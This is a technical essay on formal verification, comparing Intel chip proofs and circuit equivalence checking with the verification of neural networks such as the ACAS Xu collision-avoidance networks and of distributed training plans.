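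Engineers had assumed that wrong guesses were harmless because the processor undid their results. Intel's proof for each microinstruction covered only the written-back result, not the contents of the cache or the time an operation takes, so every proof could be correct while the chip leaked secrets. Kocher and colleagues argued that a sound solution would require instruction sets to specify what information a processor may leak.

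Bar Kama and Kaivola later used symbolic simulation to check a new property of the execution cluster, that a microinstruction's result depends only on its own source data. A successful functional proof guarantees this if the specification defines the whole result. But designers leave some results undefined, for instance when no later step will use them, and the functional proofs ignored what the circuit wrote in those cases.

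Named variables made the new check simple. If an operation has sources a and b, the formula for its result should contain only variables from a and b. Any other variable, or an X, could mean that data from elsewhere has reached the output. Engineers did not need to know the correct result, but they had to investigate each warning because an X might come from a situation that could never occur.

About 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 microinstructions wrote to the output wires that the engineers examined. For 10.6% of these 2,000, the specification left some or all of the result undefined. Most of those passed the new check, but about 44 (2.2% of the 2,000) failed. Within about two months, the engineers traced the failures to several previously unknown ways that data could leak out of the cluster.

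Stopping clocks to save power can cause one kind of leak. Suppose an operation on 16-bit numbers leaves its upper 8 bits in an internal register. The next operation is on 8-bit numbers, so the clock for the upper half stays off. If the specification leaves the upper half of the result undefined, the circuit can write out the old bits, which may belong to another program. An ordinary test would miss this because it would not check those bits.

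Intel dealt with the leaks during the design project, before they could affect users. The simplest fix is to write zeros in the undefined part, which also gives engineers a definite result to verify. However, the new property covers only the data a microinstruction writes back. Spectre uses timing and the cache, so a processor can still be vulnerable to it even if its execution cluster passes this check.

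## Proving properties of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

Intel could prove its arithmetic circuits correct because mathematics defines what they should return. Few neural networks have a job defined so clearly, but the networks built for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid mid-air collisions, come fairly close. The system's developers stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained networks to imitate the table. An early prototype has 45 small networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

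In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved several properties of these networks for every input in a stated range. The networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier methods had verified.

### Inputs with a physical meaning

Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the system's own aircraft, and the speeds of both. The choice of network depends on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, rounded to one of nine values. There are therefore 5 × 9 = 45 networks.

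The network scores each of five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One advisory, "clear of conflict", means the aircraft can keep its course. The other four are weak left and right turns at 1.5 degrees per second and strong left and right turns at 3 degrees per second.

Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. The first hidden layer has 5 × 50 weights and 50 biases, the next five have 2,550 parameters each, and the output layer has 255, for a total of 13,305. The 45 networks together have about 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 megabytes at four bytes each.

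Because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, people can write down what the network should do in a range of situations. For example, if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network should advise a strong right turn. Engineers can also compare the network with the table, but the table lists advice only for separate points. The network also covers every combination in between and can sometimes do better, so a disagreement is a reason to investigate but may not be an error.

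Developers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, the rule of three would show only that fewer than 2 in a million such encounters fail.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and searched for inputs that violate them. If the search shows that no such input exists, the property holds. The times below are totals for the networks on which the search finished.

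| Situation | Required behaviour | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Holds for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Holds for 1 network, fails for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder just ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | Holds for all 42 networks tested | 7.8 |
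| 4. Intruder just ahead, flying the same way but slower | Never "clear of conflict" | Holds for all 42 networks tested | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right | Holds (1 network) | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away | "Clear of conflict" | Holds (1 network) | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer (1 network) | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Fails (1 network) | 11 |
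| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right | Strong left | Holds (1 network) | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, previous advice strong left | "Clear of conflict" | Holds (1 network) | 5.5 |

The failure of property 2 was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so they may not output "clear of conflict" even for a distant intruder. As often happened at Intel, a failed proof had exposed a mistake in the specification. Property 8 failed because the network's output differed from the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it. But retraining can change every weight in a network, so anyone who retrains one has to repeat all its proofs.

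Property 3 shows how narrow a proved property can be. It applies when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and the two aircraft are closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second, too late for a turn of 3 degrees per second to make much difference. The proof rules out one absurd piece of advice, but it doesn't show that the system would have avoided the encounter.

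### Why the problem is hard

An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU neurons and therefore up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) linear pieces. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, can check any one piece efficiently. Reluplex extends simplex so that it doesn't have to check the pieces one by one. It gives each neuron two variables, for its values before and after the ReLU, and temporarily allows pairs of values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one at a time, and considers a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only if that neuron has needed five repairs.

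Splitting neurons into two cases only when needed worked much better than splitting them all from the start. Reluplex often had to split only about 10% of the neurons to settle the rest. It solved each of eight simple test problems in 2 to 93 seconds. The best of five general-purpose solvers solved three of them within the limit of four hours per problem.

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed that a network can represent a logical puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU neuron is enough to check a condition:

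y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

If all three are false, y = 1 − 1 = 0. If one or more are true, the ReLU returns 0 and y = 1. The network adds the results for all n conditions, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the total n. Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known algorithm does that. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks can still be easy to verify.

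### Bounding, relaxing and splitting

Most leading tools now calculate bounds on the neurons and split the problem only where those bounds are too loose. A network with one input and two neurons is enough to show the method. Suppose x lies between −2 and 2, and the network computes

N₁ = ReLU(x + 1)

N₂ = ReLU(x)

y = N₁ − N₂

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.2.

We can bound the output by bounding each neuron. Since x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, N₁ lies between 0 and 3, and N₂ lies between 0 and 2. The output is therefore at most 3 − 0 = 3. This bound is correct but too loose, because N₁ is 3 only when x is 2, and N₂ is 0 only when x is 0 or less. Like the unknown value X in Intel's symbolic simulation, the ranges allow combinations that can never occur.

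**Relax the unstable neurons.** A neuron is unstable if it can be active for some allowed inputs and inactive for others, as both neurons are here. The tool encloses the bent graph of each unstable ReLU between straight lines. N₁ never rises above the line ¾(x + 2), and N₂ never falls below the line ax, for any slope a between 0 and 1. With a = ¾,

y ≤ ¾(x + 2) − ¾x = 1.5

The bound is tighter because both lines depend on x, so the tool no longer combines values that can only occur at different inputs. The bound also depends on the slope, since a = 0 would give 3 and a = 1 would give 2.

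The bound of 1.5 still doesn't prove that y stays below 1.2, so the tool splits the problem into two cases, one for each state of N₂. If x is at least 0, both neurons are active and y = (x + 1) − x = 1. If x is at most 0, N₂ is 0 and N₁ is at most 1, so y is at most 1. Since y stays below 1.2 in both cases, the property is proved. If the property had set a limit of 0.9, the tool could have returned x = 1 as a counterexample.

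In a large network, the tool repeats this process through every layer and may have to check millions of cases. α,β-CROWN, the most successful of these tools, adjusts the slopes automatically and runs many calculations in parallel on graphics processors. For networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, a tool can also split the input ranges, for example by treating near and distant intruders separately.

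None of this requires knowing what individual neurons do. Intel's engineers used their knowledge of how the circuit aligned its numbers to choose the cases for floating-point addition. A network verifier instead has to choose its splits by calculating which ones are likely to tighten the bounds most.

### Merging neurons

Verifiers can also shrink the network before trying to prove anything. Elboher and colleagues (2020) merge neurons to form a smaller network that over-approximates the original, and undo some of the merging if the smaller network is too crude. This is probably the closest network verification comes to the abstractions chip engineers use.

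Suppose two neurons receive values a and b from an earlier layer, both between 0 and 1:

N₁ = ReLU(2a + b)

N₂ = ReLU(a + 3b)

output = N₁ + N₂

To prove an upper limit on the output, a tool can replace both neurons with one that uses the larger of each pair of weights, M = ReLU(2a + 3b), and count it twice. M is always at least as large as N₁ and N₂, so 2M is at least as large as the original output. The reduced network's maximum output is 10, compared with 7 for the original.

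If the property sets an output limit of 12, the tool can prove it on the reduced network, and the result carries over to the original. If the limit is 8, the reduced network violates it at a = b = 1, where its output is 10. The tool runs the original network on the same input and gets 7, so the violation is a false alarm. It then separates the merged neurons and tries the proof again. When merging neurons that lower the output, the tool must use the smaller weights instead of the larger ones.

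Chip engineers usually know which details they can leave out of a model. The reference model for the Alpha processor, for instance, had no caches because software could not observe them. A tool that merges neurons has only the weights to guide its choice of which ones to merge, so it may have to undo most of the merging before the proof succeeds.

### Progress since 2017

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The ACAS Xu benchmark now has 186 problems, including checks of the first four properties on all 45 networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other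 47. Some of these problems had originally taken days or produced no answer. One of the three tools, nnenum, did not use a graphics processor, so that hardware alone does not explain the improvement.

The 2026 competition took place in Lisbon in July, with thirteen tools and a main track of 24 benchmarks containing 3,373 problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025, and Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. The organisers also introduced a more expressive specification format, which can describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same one. Two new ACAS Xu benchmarks use only this format.

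### Size and difficulty

The largest network in the 2025 competition, an image classifier called VGG16, had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But the results for α,β-CROWN show that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard a problem is.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Inputs | Problems solved in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
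| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |

The property being proved is part of the explanation. Some of the VGG16 problems let only a single pixel change, which leaves most of the network's neurons in a fixed state. Katz and colleagues had seen the same effect on ACAS Xu. For one input to one network, they proved in six seconds that the advice stayed the same if each input value changed by up to 0.01. When they allowed changes of up to 0.1, the proof took four hours.

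The type of network also matters. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to enclose between straight lines because some of their operations do not consist of linear pieces. But the comparison in the table is not entirely fair to them, because the transformer benchmark was deliberately made difficult. The people who prepared it removed problems that a simple method could prove and those where a standard attack found a counterexample, which left 200.

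Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, changes a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. α,β-CROWN solved 171 of its 220 problems. Two networks can therefore behave identically and still differ in how easy they are to verify. Chip designers can write their code with verification in mind, and researchers can similarly train networks in ways that keep the bounds tight.

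Many of the competition's image problems concern local robustness. For the vision transformers, each of the 3,072 colour values in a picture could change by at most one step on a scale of 0 to 255. A successful proof shows that no such change alters the network's answer, but it applies only to that picture. The proof requires no definition of what a cat or a lorry looks like. The ACAS Xu properties are more useful because they cover ranges of real situations. They can do so only because the inputs have a physical meaning.

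The competition's language benchmark has a similar limit. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The tools verify only the small network, not the language model.

### Proofs about real numbers

Most verification algorithms treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of each operation. In the common 32-bit format, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. A neuron that adds 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracts 16,777,216 therefore returns 0, but it returns the correct answer, 1, if it subtracts first. Jia and Rinard showed that such rounding errors can make a network violate a property that a verifier has proved.

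The verifier's arithmetic can also be wrong. Reluplex used rounded numbers because computing with exact ones would have been at least ten times slower. It regularly measured the accumulated error and corrected it when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct proof.

The organisers of the 2025 competition found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once with an exact check of each counterexample and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The choice had a large effect on scores for SoundnessBench, a set of 50 false properties with counterexamples that standard searches rarely find. NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved, and CORA reported 18. Neither tool lost points for these false proofs under the exact check, but both scored zero with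 the tolerance. Rounding may not be the only cause, since a false proof can also come from an ordinary bug in the verifier.

For 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, but accepted small discrepancies in its output. A tool receives full points for a counterexample with such a discrepancy, but the counterexample does not count against another tool that claims a proof. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers and both receive full points. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, because even the reference program that checks the answers rounds its results.

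Intel's proofs avoided this problem because they described the actual bits in the circuit. Network verifiers can reduce it by allowing for rounding in their bounds, as PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Kaulen and colleagues also have a longer-term goal of requiring each tool to produce a proof that another program can check.

### From good advice to safe flight

A collision-avoidance system gives advice repeatedly, and each piece of advice changes the situation for the next. The ten properties each concern a single piece of advice, so even if they all held, the aircraft could still collide after a series of individually reasonable turns. Bak and Tran (2022) examined the complete loop of network and aircraft for an early ACAS Xu prototype and found it unsafe.

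*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a related benchmark, VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. It consists of nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory, with about 2,000 parameters each. The aircraft must never come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same time.

To verify the loop, a tool starts with a range of possible positions and climb rates. It calculates which advisories the network could give, works out where the aircraft could be a second later, and repeats with the new range. If the network could give different advisories within the range, the tool has to follow each one. The benchmark also allows the pilot three different accelerations when the advisory is "clear of conflict", so ten seconds of this advisory alone can produce 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences.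 Any overestimate of the range carries over to the next step and can grow until the range includes a collision that could never happen.

This analysis needs a model of how the aircraft move and how pilots respond, in addition to the network. Intel faced a similar problem when it verified one cluster and had to make assumptions about the neighbouring clusters. It could test those assumptions against the neighbours' code, but a model of a pilot has to be checked against how people fly.

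### Keeping part of the table

Where a proof fails for an ACAS Xu network, engineers can fall back on the original table, an option most networks lack. Damour and colleagues (2021) proposed a hybrid system that uses the network where a proof shows that it agrees with the table, and uses the table everywhere else. During flight, a simple program checks which region the current situation belongs to and chooses the network or the table accordingly. Engineers can verify this program by ordinary methods.

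The memory saved depends on how much the verifier can prove. If it succeeded for 95% of a 2-gigabyte table, the system would still have to store the other 100 megabytes, more than 30 times the size of the networks. But if a proof fails or takes too long, the only drawback is that the system needs more memory, since it uses the table instead.

The hybrid can be only as safe as the table, so engineers still have to examine how the table performs over a complete encounter. Other researchers had already analysed a related table-based controller to find regions where collisions cannot occur. Katz and colleagues suggested combining that kind of analysis with proofs about the networks to show that following the networks' advice prevents collisions.

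## Checking that two circuits compute the same function

Whenever software translates or changes a chip design, engineers use equivalence checking, which allows no differences between what the two versions compute. Engineers can also compare the ACAS Xu networks with the table those networks approximate, but they expect some differences.

Engineers need this check because the synthesis tool that generates the netlist also removes and rearranges gates to save space, power and time, and nobody reads the result. *Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification* (Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues, 2002) reports that 30 to 50% of the gates first generated for industrial designs are redundant. Tests of the RTL can't reveal a mistake made by the tool, so engineers have to check the netlist itself.

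By 2006 this kind of check was by far the most widely used form of formal verification in the industry, according to *Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations* by Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues. *Enabling Scalable Sequential Synthesis and Formal Verification in an Industrial Flow*, by Testa, Marakkalage and colleagues, calls a proof that the finished circuit is correct "virtually a must" in commercial design.

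### The miter

To compare two circuits, a tool joins them into a single circuit called a miter. Both circuits receive the same inputs, and each pair of corresponding outputs goes into an XOR gate, which gives 1 if they differ. If the outputs are f₁, f₂, … for one circuit and g₁, g₂, … for the other, the miter computes

(f₁ XOR g₁) OR (f₂ XOR g₂) OR …

The circuits are equivalent if no input makes this 1. To find out, the tool turns the miter into a logical formula and runs a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. A gate c = a AND b, for example, becomes three conditions:

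- (NOT c) OR a
- (NOT c) OR b
- c OR (NOT a) OR (NOT b)

One more condition requires the miter's output to be 1. If the solver finds values that satisfy every condition, those values include an input on which the circuits differ, which engineers can use for debugging. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the circuits are equivalent.

If a chip has memory, the tool pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist. It treats the stored values as extra inputs and the values about to be stored as extra outputs. If the two versions start with the same stored values and pass the comparison, their registers will match after the first clock cycle and every later one, so the tool never has to examine a sequence of cycles. It can also check each register and output separately.

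The general problem is still coNP-hard, for much the same reason as verifying ReLU networks. A circuit can check whether its inputs solve a 3-SAT puzzle, and showing that this circuit is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 is the same as showing that the puzzle has no solution. In 2006, Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues warned in *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* that many people wrongly considered equivalence checking solved, even though existing tools kept failing on larger designs and new uses.

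### SAT sweeping

Most tools simplify the miter before trying to solve it. In SAT sweeping, a tool works from the inputs towards the outputs, looking for signals inside the two circuits that always have the same value as each other.

Suppose two circuits compute the carry from adding bits a and b and an incoming carry c. The result should be 1 when at least two of the three are 1. The circuits differ in one gate, which is an OR in the first and an XOR in the second. The last two columns show each signal's values in five tests, which set a, b and c to 011, 100, 010, 110 and 001.

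| Signal | First circuit | Second circuit | Values in the first | Values in the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | a AND b | a AND b | 00010 | 00010 |
| q | a OR b | a XOR b | 11110 | 11100 |
| r | c AND q | c AND q | 10000 | 10000 |
| carry | p OR r | p OR r | 10010 | 10010 |

1. The tool simulates both circuits on the tests and looks for signals with the same values. The two versions of p, r and the carry match, but the fourth test separates the two versions of q.
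2. Starting near the inputs, the tool uses the solver to check whether the two versions of p can ever differ. They cannot, so it merges them into one signal.
3. It does the same for r. The solver finds that a = b = c = 1 makes r equal to 1 in the first circuit and 0 in the second. The tool keeps the two signals separate and adds this input to its tests, since it may also separate other pairs.
4. The solver proves that the two versions of the carry are equal, so the circuits are equivalent.

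A real tool would not need the solver for p. It can detect a second AND gate with the same inputs by keeping a table of the gates it has already processed, a method Kuehlmann and colleagues describe.

Each merge makes the miter smaller and the later proofs easier. The tool can give up on a difficult pair, because leaving two equal signals unmerged does not make the result wrong. It occasionally tries to solve the whole miter, in case the merges have already simplified it enough.

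Failed attempts to prove a pair equal take time, so it helps to rule out more pairs by simulation. After each counterexample, Mishchenko and colleagues also simulate inputs that differ from it in a single bit. This roughly halved the number of failed attempts on circuits where they had taken up most of the time.

### False negatives

A tool can make a proof smaller still by cutting the circuits at a matched signal. It discards the logic that produces the signal and treats the signal as a new input that can be 0 or 1. If the outputs still agree, the proof is valid, because it covers every value the discarded logic could produce.

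However, a cut can make equal circuits look different. If the tool cuts the carry circuits at p, the solver can set p to 0 and a, b and c to 1. The first circuit then gives 0 OR 1 = 1, and the second gives 0 OR 0 = 0. This can't happen in the real circuits, because p is 1 whenever a and b are both 1. Engineers call this a false negative. The cut is an over-approximation, like the unknown value X in Intel's symbolic simulations, so the tool has to restore some of the discarded logic before it can conclude that a difference is real.

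A well-placed cut avoids this problem. In a 64-bit adder built from 64 stages, each stage passes its carry to the next, so the final carry depends on 129 input bits, which have about 6.8 × 10³⁸ combinations. But the two carry circuits agree whatever the incoming carry is, so the tool can safely cut between stages. It then has to check 64 problems with three inputs each, or 64 × 8 = 512 combinations in total.

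### Why the method works on whole chips

This approach depends on finding enough matching signals. Burch and Singhal observed in 1998 that deriving one design from the other almost guarantees many matching points inside the two. A synthesis tool makes a long series of local changes, and each one leaves most of the circuit's signals unchanged.

Registers are particularly useful for matching up the two circuits. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, equivalence checkers usually assume that each register in one circuit has exactly one counterpart in the other, and often assume the same of each block. This lets the checkers handle even the largest chips.

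Some optimisations break the pairing. Suppose a circuit combines two signals with an AND gate and stores the result in a register. It could instead store the two signals in separate registers and combine them in the next cycle. If every register starts at 0, both versions give the same output in every cycle, but one register now corresponds to two. Engineers call this kind of change retiming.

A tool then has to compare the circuits over time and work out which stored values can occur together, much as Intel's engineers did when they wrote invariants for the Core i7. IBM's tool picks out signals that might be equal, treats them all as equal, and tries to prove each match from the starting state. If one proof fails, it revises the set of matches and starts again. Baumgartner and colleagues report that the tool could handle tens of thousands of registers, though this depended partly on finding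 many matches inside the designs.

Chip companies have mostly avoided optimisations that they cannot easily check, even strong ones, as Mishchenko and Brayton (2008) point out in *Recording Synthesis History for Sequential Verification*. The paper proposed that synthesis tools record what they change, and found that these records made checking large designs much faster and more reliable.

Testa and colleagues at the design-software company Synopsys and the Swiss university EPFL built this idea into a commercial tool. Their synthesis software supplies hints, such as which registers it has merged, and the checker confirms each hint independently before using it, so a wrong hint can waste time but cannot produce a false proof. On ten commercial designs, the extra optimisations reduced area by 2.0% and power by 1.9% on average. The new checker proved all ten results equivalent to the originals,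 which the standard checker could not do.

### Multipliers with few matching points

Two circuits can compute the same function but have very little in common inside. A multiplier, for example, forms partial products, then an accumulator adds them until only two numbers remain, and a final adder adds those two. Designers can choose among several methods for each stage.

Two circuits can add 1, 2, 3 and 4 in different ways, which makes them harder to compare. One might keep a running total, which goes from 3 to 6 to 10. The other might add the numbers in pairs to get 3 and 7, then add those to get 10. The results agree, but the 6 in the first circuit has no counterpart in the second. *Rethinking Clause Management for CDCL SAT Solvers* (2026) still ranks multipliers among the hardest circuits to check for equivalence.

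In *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), modern SAT solvers could not prove in 12 hours that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers were equal, but trying every input took four minutes. The 32 input bits have about 4.3 billion combinations, and a computer can simulate many of them with one operation. However, every extra input bit doubles the work. A circuit with 40 input bits takes about half a day, and a 64-bit multiplier has 128 input bits.

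SAT solvers can be slow on adders and multipliers because these circuits contain long chains of XOR gates, and the size of a proof can grow exponentially with the length of the chain. HybridCEC, a tool built by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, measures how dense these chains are, then chooses either the solver or exhaustive simulation for each pair of internal signals.

In one industrial miter with 12,499 gates, HybridCEC found only 113 pairs of signals that might be equal after about a million random tests. It skipped 65 of them because their circuits repeated ones it had already checked, and used the solver for 28 and exhaustive simulation for 20. The number of gates predicted difficulty poorly. The solver needed less than a hundredth of a second for a pair that involved 4,280 gates, but could not settle one with 950 gates within an hour. Exhaustive simulation settled that pair in three seconds.

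Solving the whole miter took 24 minutes. HybridCEC solved 45 of 50 such industrial problems within an hour each, while ABC, a leading academic tool, solved 25. The five that HybridCEC could not solve all had more than 14,000 gates, and 14,000 is a tiny number for a modern chip.

**Using algebra.** Multiplication has a mathematical definition, so a tool can also check a multiplier without a second circuit. It replaces each gate with a polynomial: NOT x becomes 1 − x, x AND y becomes xy, and x XOR y becomes x + y − 2xy. Consider a circuit that adds two bits and produces a sum u = x XOR y and a carry v = x AND y. It is correct if 2v + u = x + y, and substituting the polynomials gives

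2xy + (x + y − 2xy) = x + y

For a multiplier, the tool starts with the equation setting the output number equal to the product of the input numbers. It then works from the circuit's outputs back to its inputs, replacing each gate's output with an expression in that gate's inputs, until all the terms cancel.

Some fast final adders make the polynomials grow too large before they cancel. The tool AMULET2 replaces such an adder with a simple one, uses a SAT solver to prove that the two are equivalent, and applies algebra to the simpler multiplier. Previously, one program checked the algebraic proof and another checked the solver's proof, but neither confirmed that the two proofs concerned the same circuit. Both proofs could be valid without showing that the multiplier was correct.

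In *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification*, Kaufmann and Saccomani (2026) closed this gap with Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Their Lean program reads the original circuit file and constructs the miter itself. The two multipliers share everything except the final adder, so only the two adders need to be compared. They certified all 192 designs in a benchmark of 64-bit multipliers, and Lean checked each proof in under seven minutes.

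Synthesis can hide the structure that algebraic tools rely on. In *ReVEAL*, Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) optimised 64 multiplier designs in two ways, at widths of 64 and 128 bits, which gave 256 circuits. The algebraic tool AMULET2 verified only 22 of them within an hour each. Another tool, RevSCA, wrongly reported nine correct circuits as faulty because it misidentified parts of them.

The paper's own tool, ReVEAL, uses a neural network to infer a circuit's original architecture. It then takes a multiplier with that architecture from a library that AMULET2 has already verified, and checks whether the two circuits are equivalent. ReVEAL verified 255 of the 256 circuits, averaging 174 seconds and 75 megabytes of memory. The best purely algebraic tool in the comparison averaged 936 seconds and 1,374 megabytes.

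The neural network always identified the accumulator correctly. Its first prediction for the final adder was right 85% of the time, and its top three included the right one 98% of the time, so ReVEAL tries three library circuits in parallel. A wrong prediction cannot lead to a false proof, but it can make the check much slower, as a test on one 64-bit multiplier shows.

| Library multiplier used for comparison | Time to prove equivalence |
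|---|---|
| Same architecture | 3 seconds |
| Different final adder: ripple-carry | 3 seconds |
| Different final adder: Ladner–Fischer | 33 seconds |
| Different final adder: Kogge–Stone | 232 seconds |
| Different final adder: carry look-ahead | 5,083 seconds |
| Different accumulator | Not finished within the time limit |

The multipliers in this table all compute the same function, but the times differ because some share much more internal structure with the circuit under test than others. Finding a mistake is usually far easier than proving there is none. When Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues deliberately miswired three gates in each optimised 64-bit circuit, the checker took an average of 0.05 seconds to find a difference.

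### Machine-made but verifiable

Software produces netlists, like trained networks, by optimising for measurable goals. Nobody can understand either by reading it, and many parts of each have no obvious purpose. Engineers still routinely prove that netlists match their RTL, so being machine-made does not by itself make a network hard to verify.

A netlist can be verified because it has a readable source and synthesis preserves enough landmarks to connect the two. In the ReVEAL test, every library multiplier was a verified reference, but those with a different accumulator were useless in practice because they shared too few landmarks with the circuit. Chip companies deliberately protect these landmarks by usually avoiding optimisations that would have saved about 2% of the area in the designs that Testa and colleagues studied.

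AI can also write the software that does the proving. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had an AI coding agent write specialised SAT solvers, each for one family of formulas, at an average cost of $37. Formally verified checkers confirm the solvers' answers, so nobody has to trust the solvers themselves. Including checking time, the solvers were on average five times as fast as the best of four past competition winners on each family. Many recover structure that was lost when someone turned the original problem into a formula. For example, one detects formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard, then proves that they have no solution because there are more rooks than the rows can hold.

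Training provides no source to check a network against and no landmarks for matching it to another network. Synthesis must preserve a circuit's function at every step, whereas each training step is meant to change what the network computes. Two networks trained separately for the same task are even harder to match than two multipliers with different architectures, because they usually do not compute exactly the same function. The closest equivalent to a netlist is a compressed copy of a network, since the original network serves as its source.

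## Checking that two neural networks compute the same function

How closely two neural networks correspond depends on how they were made. Engineers often run the same weights in different software, and the outputs should then differ only by rounding. Compressing a network by removing neurons or storing the weights with fewer bits changes its outputs slightly, but most of its parts still correspond to parts of the original. Two networks trained separately from different random starting weights may share only their architecture and task.

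### The same model in different software

Developers usually define a language model as if one enormous processor would run it. To train the model, they divide the work among thousands of GPUs (graphics processors), which have to exchange partial results. To compute 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, for example, one GPU can compute 3 and another 8, then they exchange results and add them. If a bug leaves out the exchange, the GPUs carry on with 3 and 8 instead of 11, without crashing.

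*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports 79 bugs in the way three training systems divided up work. Testing often misses such bugs because dividing a sum changes the rounding, so engineers can't easily tell a small error from ordinary noise. They also have no single machine large enough to compute the right answer for comparison.

TrainVerify proves that the divided computation matches the original single-processor definition, which it treats as the specification. The implementation is the execution plan, which lists every calculation and exchange in one training step.

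1. TrainVerify turns the definition and the plan into graphs of operations, such as matrix multiplications, connected by the arrays of numbers that pass between them.
2. It replaces the numbers with symbols that can stand for any real number. In the example above, the definition becomes a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, and the two GPUs hold a₁b₁ and a₂b₂.
3. It cuts both graphs into short stages at points where their arrays correspond. For each stage, a solver proves that matching inputs give matching outputs.
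4. The outputs of one stage are the inputs of later ones, so the proofs together cover the whole training step.

To find the cuts, TrainVerify needs a record of how the software split each array. The training system it works with, nnScaler, normally discards this record, so Lu and colleagues changed nnScaler to keep it. Some chip-synthesis tools keep similar records for equivalence checkers.

A single stage can still contain millions of numbers. But matrix multiplication uses the same formula for every entry of the output, so TrainVerify checks much smaller matrices, and Lu and colleagues prove that the conclusion also holds at full size. The small matrices must involve every kind of calculation used at full size. If each entry came from a single product, there would be no addition to check, so TrainVerify keeps at least two products per entry.

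On one 32-core machine, TrainVerify took eight hours to verify a plan for training Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) on 8,192 GPUs, and nine hours to verify one for DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) on 2,048 GPUs. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs in plans for a smaller model, and TrainVerify detected each one within a minute. It also found new errors in nnScaler, where some plans split a text between GPUs but encoded word positions as if each piece were the start of the text.

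The weights are symbols as well, so the proof holds whatever values training gives them, and engineers can complete it before training starts. This lets TrainVerify handle models thousands of times larger than network verifiers can. The proof relies entirely on designed structure and doesn't cover what the model learns. It also assumes that the definition is correct, ignores rounding, and does not check the low-level code that carries out each operation or sends data between GPUs.

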